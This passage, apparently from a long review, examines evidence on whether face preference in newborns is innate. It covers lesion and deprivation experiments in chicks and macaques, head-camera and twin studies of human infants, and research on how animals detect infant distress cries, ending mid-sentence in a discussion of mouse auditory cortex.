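The best evidence for two separate systems comes from Horn and Johnson's operations on the forebrain region IMHV. Damaging it stopped chicks from learning to prefer an individual hen but spared their general preference for hens. Chicks that lost the region before seeing anything did not learn to prefer any object the experimenters showed them, and chicks that lost it shortly after imprinting no longer preferred the object they had imprinted on. The region is therefore necessary both for forming the attachment and for expressing it afterwards.

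After the damage, the chicks could still learn which of two pedals to step on to see an attractive object, so the damage had not simply made them unable to learn or uninterested in what they saw. But they could not learn to avoid a kind of food they disliked, which means IMHV is not used only for social learning.

The brain region IMHV may also help chickens recognise one another later in life. Bolhuis, Johnson, Horn and Bateson raised small groups of females with one male each and gave the females a choice of males at three months. Intact females approached an unfamiliar male of the familiar strain more than the male they had grown up with or a male of a new strain. Females that had lost IMHV on their first day had no preference among the three, although they seemed normal in other ways.

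These experiments show that the preference for hens does not depend on the tissue that imprinting needs, but they do not show that imprinting can work without the preference. Morton and Johnson describe no operation that leaves a chick able to imprint but with no preference for hens. The two abilities may therefore share some circuitry, with imprinting requiring an additional part.

Horn, Johnson and Bolhuis proposed that the inborn preference draws chicks toward hens and that a separate system learns whatever the chick attends to. Morton and Johnson acknowledge that this model partly inspired their distinction between CONSPEC and CONLERN in human infants. The comparison is limited because infants turn toward faces within minutes of birth, while chicks take hours to develop their preference for hens, and because walking up to an object involves more than looking at it. The chick experiments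 made the human theory plausible, but it still needs evidence from infants.

### Face patterns and moving dots

A stuffed hen differs from a box in many ways, so a preference for the hen can't show whether chicks respond to the arrangement of a face. In 2010 Rosa Salva, Regolin and Vallortigara used simple drawings of faces to test newly hatched chicks that had never seen a face. The chicks preferred to approach the face-like drawing over others that were equally symmetrical and structured, regardless of how many features were in the upper half. Sgadò and colleagues report that the alternatives included patterns as top-heavy as the face. This result is clearer than any from human newborns, who seemed to be drawn to a top-heavy pattern about as much as to a face.

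Kobylkov and Vallortigara argue from the chick results and the recordings from newborns' scalps that neither species has a general bias toward top-heavy patterns. That is reasonable for chicks, but the looking experiments from Padua found such a bias directly in human newborns, and results from chicks can't refute them. The two species may have detectors of different precision.

In the next experiment, Rosa Salva and colleagues showed chicks and human newborns the same two pictures, a human face and visual noise with the same spatial frequencies and distribution of colours. The chicks could walk toward either end of a runway, and they approached the face and stayed near it. The newborns looked at the face longer than at the noise. A general sensitivity to certain spatial frequencies can't explain these preferences, because the pictures were matched for them. But the noise did not look like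 an object, so the chicks and newborns might have preferred other objects to it too. The experiment is most informative alongside the earlier ones, which compared faces with patterns that did look like objects. Later work found that reversing light and dark affects chicks' responses to faces, as it does in human newborns.

Biological motion also attracts chicks, so they can find company without seeing a face. According to Matsushima and colleagues, this preference is fairly weak in completely inexperienced chicks, but seeing almost any movement, even randomly moving dots, strengthens it. Chicks with a stronger preference later imprint better, and animations of biological motion are more effective for imprinting than other animations. Matsushima and colleagues believe that this preference appears before the one for hens and guides early learning. If they are right, it would help solve the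 timing problem, because a mother's movement could draw a chick to her before her head does.

Thyroid hormone seems to connect the movement preference with imprinting. When a chick sees something move, blood vessels in its forebrain produce more of an enzyme that converts the hormone into its active form. The active hormone enters the region that Horn studied, now known as IMM, where it strengthens learning and can reopen the period for imprinting. It also strengthens the preference for biological motion. This resembles the "learn now" signal that Morton and Johnson considered. However, random movement has much the same effect as a walking animal, so the hormone can't signal that a conspecific is present. It is more like a general signal that enables learning, and the chick's preferences then influence what it learns about.

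A preference that is innate in the sense used here can still be impaired if something disturbs the embryo. Sgadò and colleagues describe experiments in which exposing chick embryos to valproic acid, an epilepsy drug that raises the risk of autism in humans, impaired the chicks' attraction to a stuffed hen, to animal-like movement and to face-like patterns. These chicks had no less experience with faces than other chicks.

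### Face-selective cells in inexperienced chicks

The behaviour of these chicks shows that they can detect faces, but not how their brains do it. Kobylkov, Vallortigara and colleagues recorded from single neurons in the caudolateral nidopallium of young chicks that had never seen a face. Sgadò and colleagues compare this high-level part of the forebrain to the human prefrontal cortex. Some of the neurons responded strongly to a schematic face, but much less when it was upside down or its features were arranged asymmetrically. They also responded less to isolated parts of the face and to versions with altered spatial frequencies.

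The chicks had no experience of faces, yet individual neurons in their brains distinguished upright patterns from inverted ones. The recordings from adult monkeys did not combine these two conditions. The chick recordings matter to the debate over infants because they show that, in at least one vertebrate species, the brain can develop cells selective for the arrangement of a face without the animal having seen one.

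The recordings do not show that these cells cause chicks to approach faces. Testing that would require silencing the cells and seeing whether the chicks still choose the face. The researchers could detect a face-like pattern from the neurons' combined activity soon after the pattern appeared, which suggests to Kobylkov and Vallortigara that the neurons receive the signal from an earlier stage below the forebrain's higher areas. They don't know where that stage is, but the amygdala is one candidate because social sights activate it in newly hatched chicks.

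### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Monkeys are closer to humans but much harder to test in this way, because they need months of care. Morton and Johnson could cite a 1966 experiment by Sackett on rhesus monkeys reared in isolation, which suggested that monkeys do not have to learn some responses to facial expressions. Two later experiments kept monkeys from seeing faces but gave them much more company.

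In Sugita (2008), *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, masked human carers raised ten infant macaques without letting them see any faces for six months to two years. Before the monkeys saw a real face, Sugita showed them photographs and measured where they looked. He reports that they preferred both human and monkey faces to other objects and could tell individual faces of both species apart.

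Each monkey then spent a month seeing either human or monkey faces. Afterwards, they readily distinguished faces of that species but had trouble with the other. Up to a year later, they still favoured the species they had seen first, even though they were by then living with other monkeys. Experience seemed to have narrowed a broad inborn ability. McKone, Crookes and Kanwisher (2008) soon counted this result among the striking new findings that had overturned the traditional view that face recognition develops slowly, mainly through experience.

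Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) got very different results in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*. They raised three rhesus macaques at Harvard Medical School with carers who wore welders' masks. The carers handled and played with the infants several times a day and gave them toys and furry substitute mothers that moved. A curtain hid the other monkeys in the room, but the infants could hear and smell them. Four control monkeys grew up able to see other monkeys normally.

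The deprivation lasted about a year but wasn't total. The monkeys saw pictures of faces during tests, which took at most two hours a week, and faces made up only a small part of that. The monkeys saw no such pictures until they were more than 90 days old.

During brain scans, the monkeys saw pictures of faces, hands and objects in 20-second blocks. The control monkeys had four or five face patches in the usual places. The deprived monkeys had weak, inconsistent responses to faces or no face-selective response at all. To check for weak patches hidden in the noise, the team compared the pattern of face responses across sessions, leaving out places that responded more to objects. The patterns correlated at 0.72 on average in the controls and 0.02 in the deprived monkeys, so any remaining preference for faces was not in a stable location.

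The rest of the deprived monkeys' visual cortex had developed well, and the regions that responded to bodies, hands and scenes were in roughly the normal places. Their hand-selective regions were larger on average than those of the controls (311 cubic millimetres compared with 202). Poor eyesight or general neglect is therefore unlikely to explain why only the face patches were missing.

The team also tracked the monkeys' eyes while they looked freely at 266 pictures for three seconds each. Nineteen contained prominent faces and hands. To compare regions of different sizes, the researchers subtracted the percentage of the picture a region covered from the percentage of looking time it received, so random looking would score near zero. All four controls looked significantly more at faces than at hands, and all three deprived monkeys did the reverse. In pictures with neither faces nor hands,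 the two groups looked at much the same things, especially edges and small dark areas.

Three animals are too few to show how common such results would be, but the difference appeared in every monkey and over repeated sessions. The behaviour also makes sense, because people wearing gloves had fed and played with the deprived monkeys, so hands were probably the most interesting body parts the monkeys knew.

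### Can the two monkey experiments both be right?

Arcaro and colleagues argue that Sugita's results do not contradict theirs. They say his deprived monkeys looked more at faces than objects on average, but the difference was statistically significant only in his control monkeys. They make the same criticism of his evidence that the deprived monkeys could tell faces apart. If they have read the statistics correctly, Sugita's experiment does not establish an inborn preference, but it does not rule one out either, because a study of ten animals could easily miss a modest effect.

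The age of the monkeys may also matter. Arcaro and colleagues first tested where the deprived monkeys looked at about three months of age. In human infants, the early preference for faces that Morton and Johnson attributed to CONSPEC seemed to fade between four and six weeks, and monkeys develop faster than humans. An inborn preference might therefore have faded before the tests began. Sgadò and colleagues cite work on rhesus monkeys raised without faces and tested at only three weeks. They take this as evidence of a coarse inborn representation of faces that experience quickly refines.

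The original two-process theory can therefore explain most of the Harvard results. If the cortex learns faces from examples, monkeys that see almost no faces should not develop face patches. Once CONSPEC has faded, nothing should make them look at faces in ordinary pictures. The results are harder to reconcile with the 2015 revision, in which the inborn mechanism keeps directing the eyes to faces throughout life. Defenders of that version would have to argue that free viewing is a poor test of it or that the mechanism stops working if the animal never sees a face.

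Arcaro and colleagues anticipated this kind of defence. They reply that a preference for faces that needs exposure to faces to maintain it is a weak sort of inborn preference, and hard to distinguish from a learned one. They are right that the idea of an inborn preference becomes hard to refute if deprivation can always explain its absence. But a fair test would use an animal in its first days, before it has seen a face. The chicks passed such a test, so it is reasonable to expect an inborn preference in young monkeys, though this does not show that they have one.

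### A map of the retina in place of a face template

Face patches appear in nearly the same places in every normally reared monkey. If the brain doesn't set aside tissue for faces, this consistency needs another explanation. Arcaro and colleagues base theirs on the *retinotopic map*, in which neighbouring parts of the visual cortex receive signals from neighbouring parts of the retina. Newborn monkeys already have such maps, even in the areas that will later recognise objects. Some of these areas receive signals mainly from the centre of vision, and others mainly from the periphery.

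On this account, infants first learn what is worth looking at. Faces attract them because faces move, have suitable contrast and come with food and comfort. Looking straight at faces repeatedly activates the parts of the cortex that represent the centre of vision. Connections that are active together strengthen, while rarely used ones weaken. Nearby cells with similar responses reinforce one another, and groups of cells compete for space. Over several months, this produces clusters of cells that respond most strongly to faces, in places determined by the map. Scenes cover the whole visual field, so the regions for them develop in areas that represent the periphery.

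The scans fit this account well. In the controls, several face patches lay in areas that favoured the centre of vision, while scene regions lay in areas that favoured the periphery. The deprived monkeys lacked face patches but had normal maps of the visual field, so growing up without faces had not disrupted the underlying arrangement. Livingstone's laboratory had also found that monkeys trained intensively with artificial symbols develop symbol-selective regions, which evolution cannot have prepared. In normally reared monkeys, face patches develop gradually over five or six months.

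Kobylkov and Vallortigara object that the scans can't rule out a face detector below the cortex, which could direct an infant's eyes even if the cortex has no face patches. Even in the cortex, a few scattered face-selective neurons might be too sparse for a scanner to find. The two researchers also point out that the control monkeys looked at faces before their face patches had formed. Arcaro and colleagues see this early looking as a cause of the patches, but a separate inborn detector could equally explain it.

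The last point does not favour either side. The controls had been seeing faces since birth and could have learned to look at them long before the slower changes in the cortex became visible in a scan. The objection about scattered neurons is stronger, particularly since the chick recordings showed face-selective cells but no evidence of a face patch.

Kobylkov and Vallortigara also ask why central vision would suit faces if evolution had not shaped it to perceive things as important as faces. But sharp central vision also helps in examining food, branches and hands. The face-selective area in people blind from birth is a bigger problem for the retinal-map explanation, because these people have never looked at anything.

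The map and an inborn detector are compatible. The map explains where the face patches develop if the animal looks at faces, but not why it looks at them. Arcaro and colleagues attribute the looking to reward and general visual biases, including the attraction to small dark areas that both groups of monkeys shared. If that attraction were slightly stronger for dark areas arranged like eyes and a mouth, it would amount to a crude face detector. The Harvard tests began too late to show whether newborn monkeys have such a bias.

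### After the masks came off

The effects of deprivation on the cortex seem to last. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a later review from the same laboratory, reports that the deprived monkeys' face-selective regions never became as strong as those of normally reared monkeys, even after the animals began to see faces. There may be a critical period for learning faces, or the monkeys may have had too little practice because they habitually looked elsewhere. These explanations are hard to separate when the monkeys choose where to look, but training them to look at faces for long periods might help.

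Their social lives were apparently less affected. Arcaro and colleagues report that all three joined groups of young monkeys and integrated normally, but nobody appears to have measured their relationships in detail, so subtler problems may have gone unnoticed. These monkeys had heard and smelled others of their kind from the start, and people had handled them every day. If monkeys can get along with others after a year with almost no experience of faces, other signals must be able to support much of their early social development.

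### Tortoises and fish

Tortoises get no parental care after hatching and live mostly alone, yet hatchlings with no previous visual experience prefer face-like patterns to similar alternatives. This casts doubt on the idea that an inborn attraction to faces evolved to keep infants close to their parents.

Matsushima and colleagues suggest that the preference dates back to the common ancestor of reptiles, birds and mammals. If so, it is older than the parental care it now supports in chicks and humans. Detecting faces can also help a solitary animal notice predators and rivals, but this doesn't explain why a defenceless hatchling would approach a face. Tortoises, birds and primates may instead have evolved similar preferences independently, or all inherited a more general visual bias. Their behaviour alone can't settle this. Evidence that they use the same brain cells, and that those cells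 develop in the same way, would make common descent more convincing.

Zebrafish larvae have a dedicated pathway for recognising small moving prey, which shows that a nervous system can develop quite specific detectors. Kobylkov and Vallortigara cite this pathway in reply to some researchers who think the arrangement of a face is too complicated for an inborn detector, though they admit that a face is a harder problem. Prey detection also has nothing to do with social behaviour, so the comparison makes an inborn face detector more plausible but doesn't show that one exists.

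Zebrafish also have a social circuit, but it responds to movement instead of faces. In 2022 Kappel and colleagues found cells in the thalamus of young zebrafish that respond to dots moving in short bursts, as swimming fish do. The cells receive signals from the optic tectum and send signals to parts of the hypothalamus involved in social behaviour. Destroying either the tectum or this part of the thalamus made the fish less attracted to others, but they still kept their distance when another fish came too close. The chick recordings lack this kind of causal evidence. The zebrafish circuit also shows that a detector in an old part of the brain can connect to the hypothalamus without a cortex to interpret what the animal sees.

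### People treated for cataracts

Some infants are born with cataracts so dense that they can see light but no patterns until surgeons remove the clouded lenses. Even after surgery in the first few months and many years of practice with faces, their vision is still less sharp than normal. They also still have trouble noticing changes in the spacing between facial features, and are less likely to perceive a face as a whole instead of as a set of parts.

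Infants with normal eyes are very poor at all of these things in their first months. The deprivation therefore prevents abilities that would have appeared only much later, which researchers call a *sleeper effect*. An infant can thus be learning something important about faces, or preparing the brain to learn it, without showing it in behaviour. That fits Morton and Johnson's proposal that CONLERN operates for weeks before it influences where the infant looks.

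But cataracts hide everything else along with faces, so the difficulties might come from a general lack of patterned vision. Sugita's monkeys seemed to support this explanation, because they had seen plenty of patterns but no faces, and he reported that they could tell faces apart the first time they saw them. Any early patterned vision might therefore be enough to prepare the brain, with faces needed only later to specialise it. This is less certain if Arcaro and colleagues are right about Sugita's statistics. Their own monkeys also had normal patterned vision from birth but did not develop face patches, so patterned vision alone is not enough for face patches to form.

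## Whether early looking at faces shapes later social learning

Monkeys that grew up without seeing faces did not develop normal face patches, so the cortex probably needs to see faces to specialise in them. In the two-process theory, an innate bias towards faces, called CONSPEC, ensures that infants see enough of them. Infants prefer faces at birth and become experts on them later, but this would also be true if carers put so many faces in front of them that the bias made no difference. Whether the bias contributes to later expertise is the least tested part of the theory.

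### What a causal test would need

The number of hours an infant has spent looking at faces by a given age is

H = T · a · p,

where T is the number of hours it has been awake, a is the share of that time when a face is in view, and p is the share of the face's time in view that the infant spends looking at it. Carers largely determine a, and an inborn bias would mainly raise p. A causal test would have to change p early in life, leave everything else alone, and measure face recognition or social learning months later. It would also have to establish how much learning depends on H. If an infant learns most of what it can from the first hundred hours, another ten will add little.

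Such a test could silence the colliculus in newborn monkeys, then leave some to find faces for themselves and put faces directly in front of the others. If the theory is right, only the first group should learn faces poorly. Researchers could not do this to human infants. A milder experiment might teach randomly chosen parents to attract their infant's gaze, but it would change the parents' behaviour as well as the infant's.

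### How often infants have a face in view

Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith (2015), in *The Faces in Infant-Perspective Scenes Change over the First Year of Life*, estimated a with small cameras attached to infants' hats. The parents of 22 infants in Indiana, aged one to 11 months, recorded an average of about four and a half hours each, mostly at home, without knowing that the researchers were interested in faces. The researchers examined one frame every five seconds and counted a face if at least three of four coders saw one.

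Sugden, Mohamed‐Ali and Moulson (2013), in *I spy with my little eye*, had used the same method with one- and three-month-olds. According to *Face Processing in Early Development*, Sugden and Moulson later recorded about 170 hours of video from 40 three-month-olds. Nikolov and D'Souza (2026), in *Non‐Linear Changes in Face Availability During Naturalistic Playtime Across the First Years*, recorded 29 children playing at home and used a program to find the faces in the recordings.

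| Study | Age | Share of time with a face in view |
|---|---|---|
| Sugden and colleagues | 1 and 3 months | 25% |
| Sugden and Moulson | 3 months | 21% |
| Jayaraman and colleagues | Youngest infants | Nearly 25% |
| Jayaraman and colleagues | Oldest infants, near 11 months | About 8% |
| Nikolov and D'Souza | 2 to 30 months, during play | About 20% |

The last figure is probably too low, because the program missed about a fifth of the faces that people could find.

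Young infants also get a good view of faces. For the youngest infants in Indiana, most faces were less than two feet away, close enough for a newborn to make out the iris of an eye. At every age, more than half the faces showed both eyes. The infants saw eight different people on average, but most of the faces belonged to a few of them. Damon, Quinn and Pascalis (2021) cite a finding that a three-month-old's main carer accounts for 44% of the time the infant has a face in view, and the second main carer for 17%.

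Jayaraman and colleagues use published figures for how long infants sleep to estimate that a three-month-old has been awake for about 800 hours and has had a face in view for about 210 of them. By 11 months, the totals are about 3,100 and 620. *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* reports that people are in view as often for two-year-olds as for newborns, but that older children see more of other people's hands and less of their faces.

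These figures challenge the theory because the infant does little to produce them. Much of what newborns see depends on what carers put close to them, which is often the carer's own face (Jayaraman and Smith, 2020). Nikolov and D'Souza found that the apparent size of faces varied more for younger infants, as we would expect if carers were moving their faces in and out of view while the infant stayed where it was.

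A rough calculation suggests that a weak bias toward faces would add little practice. The newborns in Khan and colleagues' experiment spent 54.75% of their looking time on a face rather than a toy. If infants looked at faces for that share of the 210 hours, they would have about 115 hours of practice by three months, compared with 105 if they had no preference. The true difference could be larger or smaller, because real faces compete with a whole room rather than one toy. But newborns can prefer their mother's face after only about four hours with her, and ten extra hours would hardly matter for learning that fast.

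A head camera records what is in front of the infant's head, not where its eyes are pointing. In experiments where children wore eye trackers while playing with a parent, only 2% to 12% of the children's visual attention went to faces, according to *Making Machine Learning Accessible for Developmental Science*. Those sessions last only minutes, and the number of toys within reach affects the result, but they show that a child can mostly ignore a nearby face.

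Jayaraman and colleagues don't regard their data as evidence against an inborn template. They think that natural selection often protects important abilities by giving them several overlapping causes, and that attentive carers and a bias toward faces may be two of them. This is plausible, but it makes the bias harder to test. Losing it might not visibly harm an infant with attentive carers, yet still matter to one whose carers were often absent.

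### When infants see different faces

The faces that Sugden and colleagues recorded were mostly female (70%), adult (81%) and of the infant's own race (96%), which are the kinds young infants tend to prefer. The researchers concluded that experience drives the development of face processing. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, noted that they had not tested whether each infant's own experience changed its perception. Reynolds and Roth cite a better test of this, in which three- and four-month-olds, who usually prefer female faces, preferred male ones if they had been raised mainly by men. This supports the idea that infants learn from the faces around them, but it doesn't show whether they needed an inborn bias to do so.

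The Covid-19 pandemic changed the faces that many infants saw. In *Infants' Visual Preference for Upright Faces During the COVID‐19 Pandemic in Japan* (Shirai, Kawai and colleagues, 2025), parents tested 64 infants at home between July 2021 and November 2022. Half were four to five months old and half were seven to eight months old. On a tablet, each infant saw an upright face beside the same face upside down, both with and without a mask. Both age groups preferred the upright face with or without a mask, and the preference was stronger when the faces were masked.

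Shirai and colleagues suggest that the infants had become used to masks. Most parents reported that the majority of people their infant had met wore one. But the researchers had no infants from before the pandemic to compare them with, so the stronger preference might have another cause. For example, a mask hides the features in the lower half of the face, which makes the pattern more top-heavy. But infants seem to lose their preference for top-heavy geometric patterns by about three months, which counts against this explanation.

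Other pandemic studies do not agree well with this one. Shirai and colleagues describe work by Galusca and colleagues in which three- to six-month-olds had no clear preference between upright and inverted masked faces, and nine- to 12-month-olds preferred the inverted ones. DeBolt and Oakes found that six- to nine-month-olds recognised a face as new only if it was unmasked in the test, whether or not the face they had learned wore a mask. In a brain-imaging study by Yates and colleagues, the fusiform face area of infants scanned before the pandemic responded less to a face as the face was repeated, whereas in infants scanned afterwards it responded more.

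The change in the brain response might come from seeing masks, but infants also had fewer visitors and outings during the pandemic. People rarely wore masks at home, where young infants see most faces, so the change in experience may have been modest. The main limitation is that masks changed which parts of a face infants could see without changing how strongly infants were inclined to look at faces. Masks therefore provide a natural experiment on what CONLERN learns from, but do not test what CONSPEC contributes.

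### Twins and later language

If carers provide roughly the same faces to two infants but one looks at them more, we can ask whether that infant learns more. We can also ask where the difference in looking comes from. Researchers do this by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If A is the share of the differences between infants that comes from genes, and C is the share that comes from surroundings the twins have in common, then the correlations within pairs should be roughly

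r(identical) = A + C and r(fraternal) = A/2 + C,

so that

A = 2[r(identical) − r(fraternal)].

A is the *heritability*. The remaining share, E, comes from experiences the twins do not have in common, and from errors of measurement.

In *Infants’ looking preferences for social versus non-social objects reflect genetic variation*, Portugal, Viktorsson and colleagues (2023) tested 536 Swedish twins aged five months. Each infant saw six 20-second displays, each containing a face, a car, a bird, a mobile phone and a scrambled version of the face. Infants looked first at the face in 30% of trials and spent 44% of their looking time on it, compared with the 20% expected by chance for both. The preference had become much stronger than any seen in newborns.

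For the share of looking time, the correlation was 0.46 in identical twins and 0.21 in fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.50, and the statistical model gave 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.57). For first looks, which researchers think depend more on the subcortical route, heritability was only 0.19 (0.04 to 0.33). Neither measure showed an effect of shared surroundings.

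Heritability helps explain why infants differ in how they look at faces, but not why nearly all of them do so. An inborn detector that worked identically in everyone would have a heritability of zero. The low heritability of first looks could therefore mean that natural selection has left little variation in such a useful trait, as Portugal and colleagues suggest. It could also mean that six trials are too few to measure first looks reliably, because measurement error adds to E and lowers the estimate of A.

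The study found no effect of shared environment, which suggests that differences between households, including how often parents show their faces, do little to explain why some five-month-olds have a stronger preference for faces than others. Perhaps almost every infant in the study saw enough faces that seeing more made little difference. The families were better off than the Stockholm average, and a sample with more varied homes might give a different result.

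Looking at faces in infancy was only weakly linked to later development. Infants who looked at faces for longer at five months understood slightly more words at 14 months, according to their parents, but looking time explained only 1.8% of the variation in word comprehension among 420 children. This link was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for length of pregnancy. Looking time did not predict how many words the children said at 24 months, and first looks predicted none of the later measures of language, social communication and self-control.

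If small differences in early orienting had large effects on social learning, infants' first looks should have predicted some later outcome. But the test came about three months after CONSPEC is supposed to fade, and parents reported vocabulary and social behaviour, not how well their children recognised faces. Even a strong link would not have shown that looking caused the outcome, since the same genes might affect both looking and language. Comparing identical twins who look at faces to different degrees would remove that problem. Another would remain, because an infant that looks at people may get more response from them, a possibility Portugal and colleagues raise. More conversation might then improve its language even if more practice with faces did not.

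### Infants with a family history of autism

Autism often involves unusual attention to people. It also runs in families, so researchers can start following infants who have an autistic sibling before any diagnosis. Under the two-process theory, these infants should look less at faces from birth if CONSPEC is impaired. If CONSPEC works but the later system fails to take over, they should look at faces normally at first and fall behind after the first couple of months.

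Di Giorgio and colleagues reported in 2016 that newborns with a family history of autism differed from other newborns in their visual preferences for social patterns. Family history is a poor substitute for a diagnosis, however, because most younger siblings of autistic children do not develop autism. Jones and Klin reported in 2013 that infants later diagnosed with autism looked at eyes at two months, but did so less and less up to six months. Gangi and colleagues reported in 2021 that two separate groups of infants who were developing autism also looked at faces less over time.

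A failed handover from CONSPEC to CONLERN would produce a normal start followed by a decline, at about this age. The normal start is hard to explain if autism begins with a missing face detector. But the pattern does not establish that the handover failed, because infants might learn faces normally and find them less rewarding, or start to prefer other things as their attention develops. The decline might also be an early sign of autism rather than one of its causes. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to test whether increasing the infants' looking changed their later social development.

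Genes affect some of these habits strongly. Portugal and colleagues cite Constantino and colleagues (2017) as evidence that young children's tendency to look at eyes or mouths is highly heritable. Portugal's group estimated the heritability of this tendency at 0.57 at five months. But they found no link between looking at faces and the known genetic variants associated with autism. Those variants may predict too little for a test of this size to detect a link.

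### Whether there is one social drive

In the Swedish twins, looking at eyes and looking at faces were almost unrelated, although both might seem to show the same interest in people. The correlation was 0.11, with no significant overlap in the genes behind them. In *Lack of concordance among infant social attention measures*, Viktorsson and Astor (2026) directly tested whether such measures are related in 50 ten-month-olds. They measured whether each infant looked more at a singing woman's eyes or her mouth, how much it looked at a face among other objects, and how often it looked where another person was looking (*gaze following*).

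As a group, the infants looked more at eyes than mouths, spent 53% of their time looking at the face, compared with 25% expected by chance, and followed gaze more often than not. But an infant who did one of these things a lot was no more likely to do the others.

| Measures compared | Correlation | Bayes factor in favour of no correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at eyes and gaze following | −0.20 | 3.8 |
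| Looking at eyes and looking at faces | −0.10 | 6.9 |
| Gaze following and looking at faces | 0.04 | 8.2 |

A Bayes factor of 3.8 means that the results are 3.8 times as probable if there is no correlation as they are under the alternative. That is only moderate evidence, and Viktorsson and Astor acknowledge that 50 infants are too few to detect small or medium effects. Unreliable tests also hide real correlations. If R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of two tests, then

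r(observed) = r(true) · √(R₁R₂),

so two tests with reliabilities of 0.4 would turn a true correlation of 0.5 into 0.2. The gaze-following score came from at most six trials per infant, so this may well have happened.

The largest of the three correlations, −0.20 between gaze following and looking at eyes, may agree with earlier work. Tenenbaum and colleagues found that 12-month-olds who looked more at a speaker's mouth also followed gaze more (r = 0.26). Since infants who look more at the mouth generally look less at the eyes, the two findings are nearly the same result.

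Even so, a strong general drive to attend to people should have produced clear positive correlations, particularly between looking at faces and following gaze, but it did not. The measures may depend on separate abilities, some of which have little to do with people. Viktorsson and Astor cite a finding that adults who look at eyes rather than mouths also tend to look at the upper part of ordinary objects. If infants are the same, some of what researchers count as interest in eyes is a habit of looking upward. These results are compatible with the two-process theory, which only requires CONSPEC to turn the infant toward faces. They are a bigger problem for using one kind of looking to measure how social an infant is. In particular, researchers cannot treat a decline in looking at eyes among infants who develop autism as a measure of declining attention to people generally.

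## Responses to infant cries

A cry can reach an adult who is facing the other way or asleep in another room. A cry detector would therefore act mainly in the adult who hears the infant, whereas the proposed face detector acts in the infant itself. This makes it harder to establish whether a cry detector is innate or learned, because an adult mammal has had years to hear infants. But an adult can do more than turn its head in response to a cry. It can approach, carry the infant home, walk away or attack, so researchers can learn more from experiments on cries about what a detector's output leads to.

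### What a cry sounds like

An infant cries by pushing air between its vocal folds, which vibrate f₀ times per second. Listeners hear this *fundamental frequency* as pitch. In a human newborn it is usually around 400 to 600 hertz, roughly twice the pitch of a woman's speaking voice or more. A steady cry also contains tones at whole-number multiples of f₀, so the sound wave is

s(t) = a₁ sin(2πf₀t) + a₂ sin(4πf₀t) + a₃ sin(6πf₀t) + …,

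where the a's are the strengths of the tones. A real cry is not steady. Its pitch rises and falls, which gives it a melody. When the vocal folds vibrate irregularly, the orderly series of tones breaks down and the cry sounds rough. The infant also has to breathe, so the cry comes in bursts with a repetition rate of its own.

Infants of many vertebrate species sound alike in these respects. *Effect of pitch range on dogs’ response* describes their distress cries as high, loud and rough, with a pitch that tends to follow a simple slope, and suggests that infants have too little control over their vocal folds to produce anything more elaborate. If so, the similarity arises because young animals are clumsy, and a listener could exploit it with a very simple detector. The detector might respond to any loud sound that has a simple slope and satisfies

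f_low < f₀ < f_high.

This takes about as little inborn information as a template of three dark blobs.

Pitch seems to matter most to human carers, according to the research summarised in *Music training and empathy positively impact adults’ sensitivity to infant distress*. But carers can infer little from it about what is wrong. For *Infant cries convey both stable and dynamic information about age and identity*, researchers recorded 24 infants at home over several months and asked the parents why each cry had occurred. Cries of hunger, discomfort and isolation hardly differed, and not at all in pitch. The researchers conclude that a cry conveys how distressed an infant is but not the cause. They had too few pain cries to analyse (0.2% of the total), so pain may be an exception.

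### Deer that approach crying seals

In 2014 Susan Lingle and Tobias Riede tested how selective a mother's cry detector is. Through a loudspeaker, they played mule deer and white-tailed deer mothers the distress calls of infant marmots, seals, cats, bats, humans and other mammals, shifting the pitch of calls that were too high or too low into the range in which deer respond to their own fawns. The mothers approached the loudspeaker if a call's pitch was in that range, either naturally or after shifting. They did not approach when it played predator sounds, or control sounds that had the right pitch but a different structure.

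Pitch was therefore necessary but not sufficient. Within those limits, the deer seem to have ignored almost every difference between the cries of a fawn and a seal pup. Deer gain nothing by rescuing seals, so this broad response must be a side effect of a crude test that works well enough where the crying infant is usually a fawn. The experiment cannot show that the test is inborn, because the listeners were mothers and could have learned the right pitch from fawns.

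Other species must use a different range. Mouse pups call at 40 to 80 kilohertz, about a hundred times higher than a human infant's cry and well above the range of human hearing. *Effect of pitch range on dogs' response* describes pitch as a possible "rejection marker", a feature that leads a listener to ignore calls outside the species' usual range.

A crude detector makes many false alarms, and whether they matter depends on what they cost. Let p be the probability that the calling infant is the listener's own, M the cost of ignoring it if it is, and F the cost of responding if it is not. Responding pays if

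pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F/(F + M).

If losing an infant is 20 times as bad for a mother as making a wasted trip, she should respond to a cry whenever the chance that it is her own infant's exceeds about 5%. *Vocal mother-offspring communication in guinea pigs* reports behaviour that fits this reasoning. Mothers with large litters stopped nursing and approached a loudspeaker playing the calls of a separated pup, even though the calls were unfamiliar and mothers can recognise their own pups' calls. Mothers with small litters heard the same kind of call but mostly stayed where they were. The researchers think these mothers could tell that none of their pups was missing, which would make the chance that the call came from one of them nearly zero.

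### How mice learn the calls of pups

When a mouse pup strays from the nest, it makes ultrasonic calls, and its mother follows the sound and carries it back. Adult females that have never given birth or lived with pups, called *naive virgins*, rarely do this reliably, but they begin to after living with a mother and her litter for several days. Because this change doesn't require the hormones of pregnancy, researchers can study the effect of experience separately.

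Schiavo, Valtcheva and colleagues, in *Innate sensitivity and plastic mechanisms in auditory cortex for reliable maternal behavior* (2020), asked what a naive virgin's brain already responds to. They concentrated on rhythm. A pup's call consists of short syllables with gaps between them, and the length of the gaps varies. The researchers found that calls with gaps of 75 to 375 milliseconds led experienced females to retrieve pups. If a syllable lasts d seconds and the gap lasts g, the call repeats at a rate of

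1/(d + g)

syllables per second. With syllables of about 50 milliseconds, this works out at between roughly two and eight per second. A carer that recognised only one rhythm would miss many pups.

The team used a microscope to watch many neurons in the auditory cortex at once, and electrodes to measure the inputs to single cells. The cortex of experienced females responded to the whole range of gaps, while that of naive virgins responded well only to the gaps most common in real calls. The virgins' behaviour was also more sensitive to typical calls than to slower or faster ones.

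Schiavo and colleagues trace this narrow tuning to a property of the cells' inputs. A neuron receives excitation, which makes it more likely to fire, and inhibition, which makes it less likely. It fires if

E(g) − I(g) > θ,

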